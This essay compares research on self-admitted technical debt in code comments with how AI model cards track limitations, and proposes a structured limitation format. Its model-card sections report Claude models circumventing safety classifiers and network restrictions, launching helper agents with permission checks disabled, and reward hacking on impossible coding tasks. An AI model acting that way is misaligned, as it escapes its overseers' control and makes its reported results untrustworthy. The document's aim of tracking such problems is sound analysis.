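Deletions of classes and methods account for 26% of the removals in Camel and 60% in Log4j and Tomcat. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 20% to 50%, which doesn't match its table.) The researchers call most of these removals accidental, since the comment disappeared only because the code did. A few were deliberate, as in Camel, where a comment suggested replacing some lookup methods and a developer later removed those methods and recorded doing so.

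A developer can also delete a comment without changing the code. In Gerrit, a developer decided that the existing order of some items was reasonable and deleted a comment about finding a better way to sort them. In Tomcat, a developer deleted a comment with the message "Remove completed TODOs", and the history suggests that someone had done the work in an earlier commit. Other comments remain in the code after the work is done. Selvanayagam and colleagues found "TODO maxlen" beside code that already did what the comment described.

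Zampetti and colleagues found that only 131 removals (8%) had a commit message that mentioned or explained them, although their search could miss messages that used different words from the comment.

In *Wait For It*, Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019) read a sample of removals from the same five projects. In 166 of 286 cases (58%), the commit that removed the admission did not fix the problem. The share was higher for requests for clarification, such as "TODO why zero?". Developers deleted 33 of 43 of these without resolving them.

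Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of how often developers repair the problems they admit. If developers remove 60% of admissions and fix the problem in 42% of those removals, then about a quarter of all admissions are removed in a commit that also fixes the problem. The true share of repaired problems will be somewhat higher, because developers sometimes fix a problem before removing the comment or without removing it.

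Another check comes from SonarQube, a static analysis tool that estimates the time needed to repair a file. Of 815 removals in four of these projects, 438 could not be compared because there was no file to measure before the change, after it, or both. In the other 377, the estimate fell in 157 cases (42%, or 19% of all removals), stayed the same in 34% and rose in the rest. These estimates are weak evidence about any one repair, because they cover the whole file and SonarQube can't detect most of the problems that developers admit.

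### Faster repair in issue trackers

Debt that developers admit in an issue tracker seems to get repaired much sooner. Li and colleagues read 500 issues from Hadoop and Camel and found 152 cases of admitted debt, of which developers had repaired 109 (72%).

| Median time to repair or removal | Hadoop | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Debt admitted in an issue | 2.0 days | 0.9 days |
| Debt admitted in a comment (earlier study) | 159 days | 18.2 days |

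Li and colleagues advise developers to put urgent debt in the tracker, but the comparison isn't a fair test of that advice. Their sample contained only closed issues with a linked code change, so a problem still open after five years could not appear in it. Also, 70 of the 152 admissions came up while a colleague was reviewing a proposed change, when the author could often correct the problem before the code became part of the project. A "TODO" in finished code usually means someone has already decided to postpone the fix.

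A tracker doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* that, at one company that makes embedded systems (software built into devices), issues that admitted debt took significantly longer to close than other issues. But a tracker gives each problem a number, a status and a place to record what was done about it, while a limitation in a card usually has none of these.

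### One limitation in three Claude cards

Readers have to match entries by meaning to follow a limitation from one system card to the next. Anthropic's cards for three Claude models, published between June and September 2026, all describe a model getting around restrictions during internal use.

| Card | What the model did | Share of monitored completions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | Got around a restriction to achieve some version of the user's goal | Fewer than 0.01% |
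| Opus 5 | Tried to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions; more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately | Fewer than 0.01% |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks; very rarely, launched helper agents with those checks disabled | Fewer than 0.01% for the helper agents |

Each time, Anthropic measured the problem, described it differently and did not claim to have fixed it. The Opus 5 card called the rate "comparable to that of Mythos 5". The comparison is useful, but the published figure, "fewer than 0.01%", is only an upper limit. The rate could fall ninefold, from 0.009% to 0.001%, without changing that figure.

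The descriptions also cover different actions. Only the Opus 5 entry mentions network restrictions by name, and only the Mythos 5.1 entry mentions helper agents. A reader can't tell whether the new model behaved differently or Anthropic grouped similar behaviour in a new way. The entries would be easier to compare if Anthropic published the number of flagged completions, the total monitored and the version of the monitor. Even then, the rate could change because staff gave the models different kinds of work.

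Corrections to published cards can also hide a change. In its June card, Anthropic first rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", then corrected the rating to "very low". In its September card, it rated the risk as "low rather than very low". Anyone who compared the September card with an uncorrected copy of the June card would find "low" in both and miss the change.

### When the test changes

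Reward hacking is harder to follow because the tests changed along with the models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model had exploited loopholes in a customer-service policy, and that clearer wording in the policy stopped it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, points out that Anthropic praised the same behaviour in its blog post as creative problem-solving, while conceding that it could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Because the fix changed the policy and not the model, a user with a loosely worded policy could still have the problem.

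The next card, for Opus 4.6, introduced a test with coding problems that have no legitimate solution. Anthropic then updated the test for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page in an online guide to the Mythos Preview card. The guide's *Reward Hacking* page gives the rates for both models.

| Share of attempts with reward hacking | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
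| The same, with instructions not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks using a computer's screen | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with instructions not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better in every row. The comparison is fair if both models took the updated test, but a reader who compared the figures in the two original cards might be comparing different tests. The coding test may also have been small, since all four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model. If so, 45.0% and 37.5% differ by three attempts, and chance could easily explain the difference.

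A better cheating detector can also change a result when the model stays the same. In March 2026, Anthropic revised the Sonnet 4.6 card after an improved detector found nine more unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. The model's best single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. If the company had used the new detector only on the next model, that model would have seemed more prone to cheating than Sonnet 4.6.

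Automatic rewriting could make limitations even harder to follow, because readers of the new card could not tell whether a missing limitation had been fixed by the developer or dropped by the language model. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, had a language model reorganise 48 Hugging Face cards to fit a standard template. The median card lost 4.5% of its separate pieces of information. When they generated new cards from project files and research papers, the caveats and recommendations matched the originals less closely than the factual sections did.

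### Writing a limitation that others can follow

A limitation is easier to track if its entry has six parts: a permanent identifier, the conditions in which the failure occurs, a measured failure rate, the test used to measure it, a status, and an event that should trigger a review. Sidhpurwala and colleagues' proposal for numbered hazards would supply the identifier. Research on code comments is most useful for the status and the review trigger.

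The different ways in which comments disappear suggest that "open" and "fixed" are not enough. These six labels would cover most cases:

| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Open | The current version still fails the test |
| Fixed | The old version fails the test and the new one passes it |
| Accepted | The developer has decided not to repair the problem and gives the reason |
| Withdrawn | The original entry was wrong |
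| Not retested | The developer has no result for the current version |
| Retired | The developer no longer offers the affected model |

If the test has changed since the last card, the developer should run the new test on both versions of the model. Otherwise, the new card should label the deficiency "not retested".

What Maipradit and colleagues call on-hold debt is a useful model for the trigger. An on-hold comment includes a condition that must be met before developers can act. One example is "TODO: remove this code when Guice fixes its issue 745", and anyone can check whether that issue in Guice, a software library, is still open. The researchers did not count "TODO change to file when this is ready" as on hold, presumably because nobody but the comment's writer can tell what "this" is.

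They found 293 on-hold comments among 5,529 admissions, or about 5%. Their program correctly extracted 90% of the specific conditions, which were mostly bug numbers, dates and software versions. A tool could therefore alert developers when a condition is met. In LLM software, about 11% of the admissions that Selvanayagam and colleagues classified were on hold until an outside library changed, as in "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated". A card could use the same kind of trigger, such as the release of a new base model, and add a date in case the event never happens.

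Readers also want to know what to do about a limitation in the meantime. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) worked with 16 developers to find out what makes a risk report useful. The developers wanted a clearly structured report that describes risks specific to the model, links them to real uses, ranks them by priority and gives practical ways to reduce each one. The researchers then built RiskRAG, a tool that drafts such reports from the cards of similar models and records of past incidents.

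A study of RiskRAG asked 50 developers to write an email seeking approval to use a model for screening job applicants. Each developer saw one RiskRAG report and the risk sections of one ordinary model card, and 74% preferred RiskRAG. On a five-point scale, they rated RiskRAG 4.08 for offering clear ways to reduce risks, compared with 3.08 for the ordinary card. RiskRAG did not score significantly higher for being easy to understand or relevant to the task.

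In a larger study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between pairs of similar models. With RiskRAG, developers and designers explained their choices significantly better, but media professionals did not. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading the risk information. Their confidence fell more with RiskRAG, but the difference was not significant. The researchers link the loss of confidence to more cautious reasoning.

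These studies tested how people use a risk report, not whether developers repair the problems it lists. RiskRAG also includes risks taken from similar models. Like copied warnings, these risks need to be tested on the model itself before its card lists them as known limitations.

The format can add much to the vague warning that Liang and colleagues quote, "it may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model". In the version below, all details are invented, including the model's task of sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

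| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | BIAS-03, first listed for version 1.0 |
| Conditions | English reviews that mention a gay character; other languages not tested |
| Measured rate | Replacing "straight" with "gay" changed 31 of 400 positive ratings to negative (7.8%); the reverse replacement changed 4 of 400 (1.0%) |
| Test | Paired-review test, version 2, run on model version 1.2 on March 3, 2026; reviews and code published |
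| Status | Open; version 1.1 had a rate of 8.3% on the same test |
| Review | When the developer retrains the model or replaces BERT, and by September 1, 2026 at the latest |
| Until then | Don't use the ratings to rank or remove reviews of films with gay characters without a human check |

Suppose the developer replaces BERT in version 2.0, and 5 of 400 ratings change from positive to negative in the same test. The next card should keep the identifier BIAS-03 and give both results. The status should stay "open" unless the developer had already published a pass mark that 5 out of 400 meets. If the developer hasn't run the test on version 2.0, the entry should stay in the card with the status "not retested".
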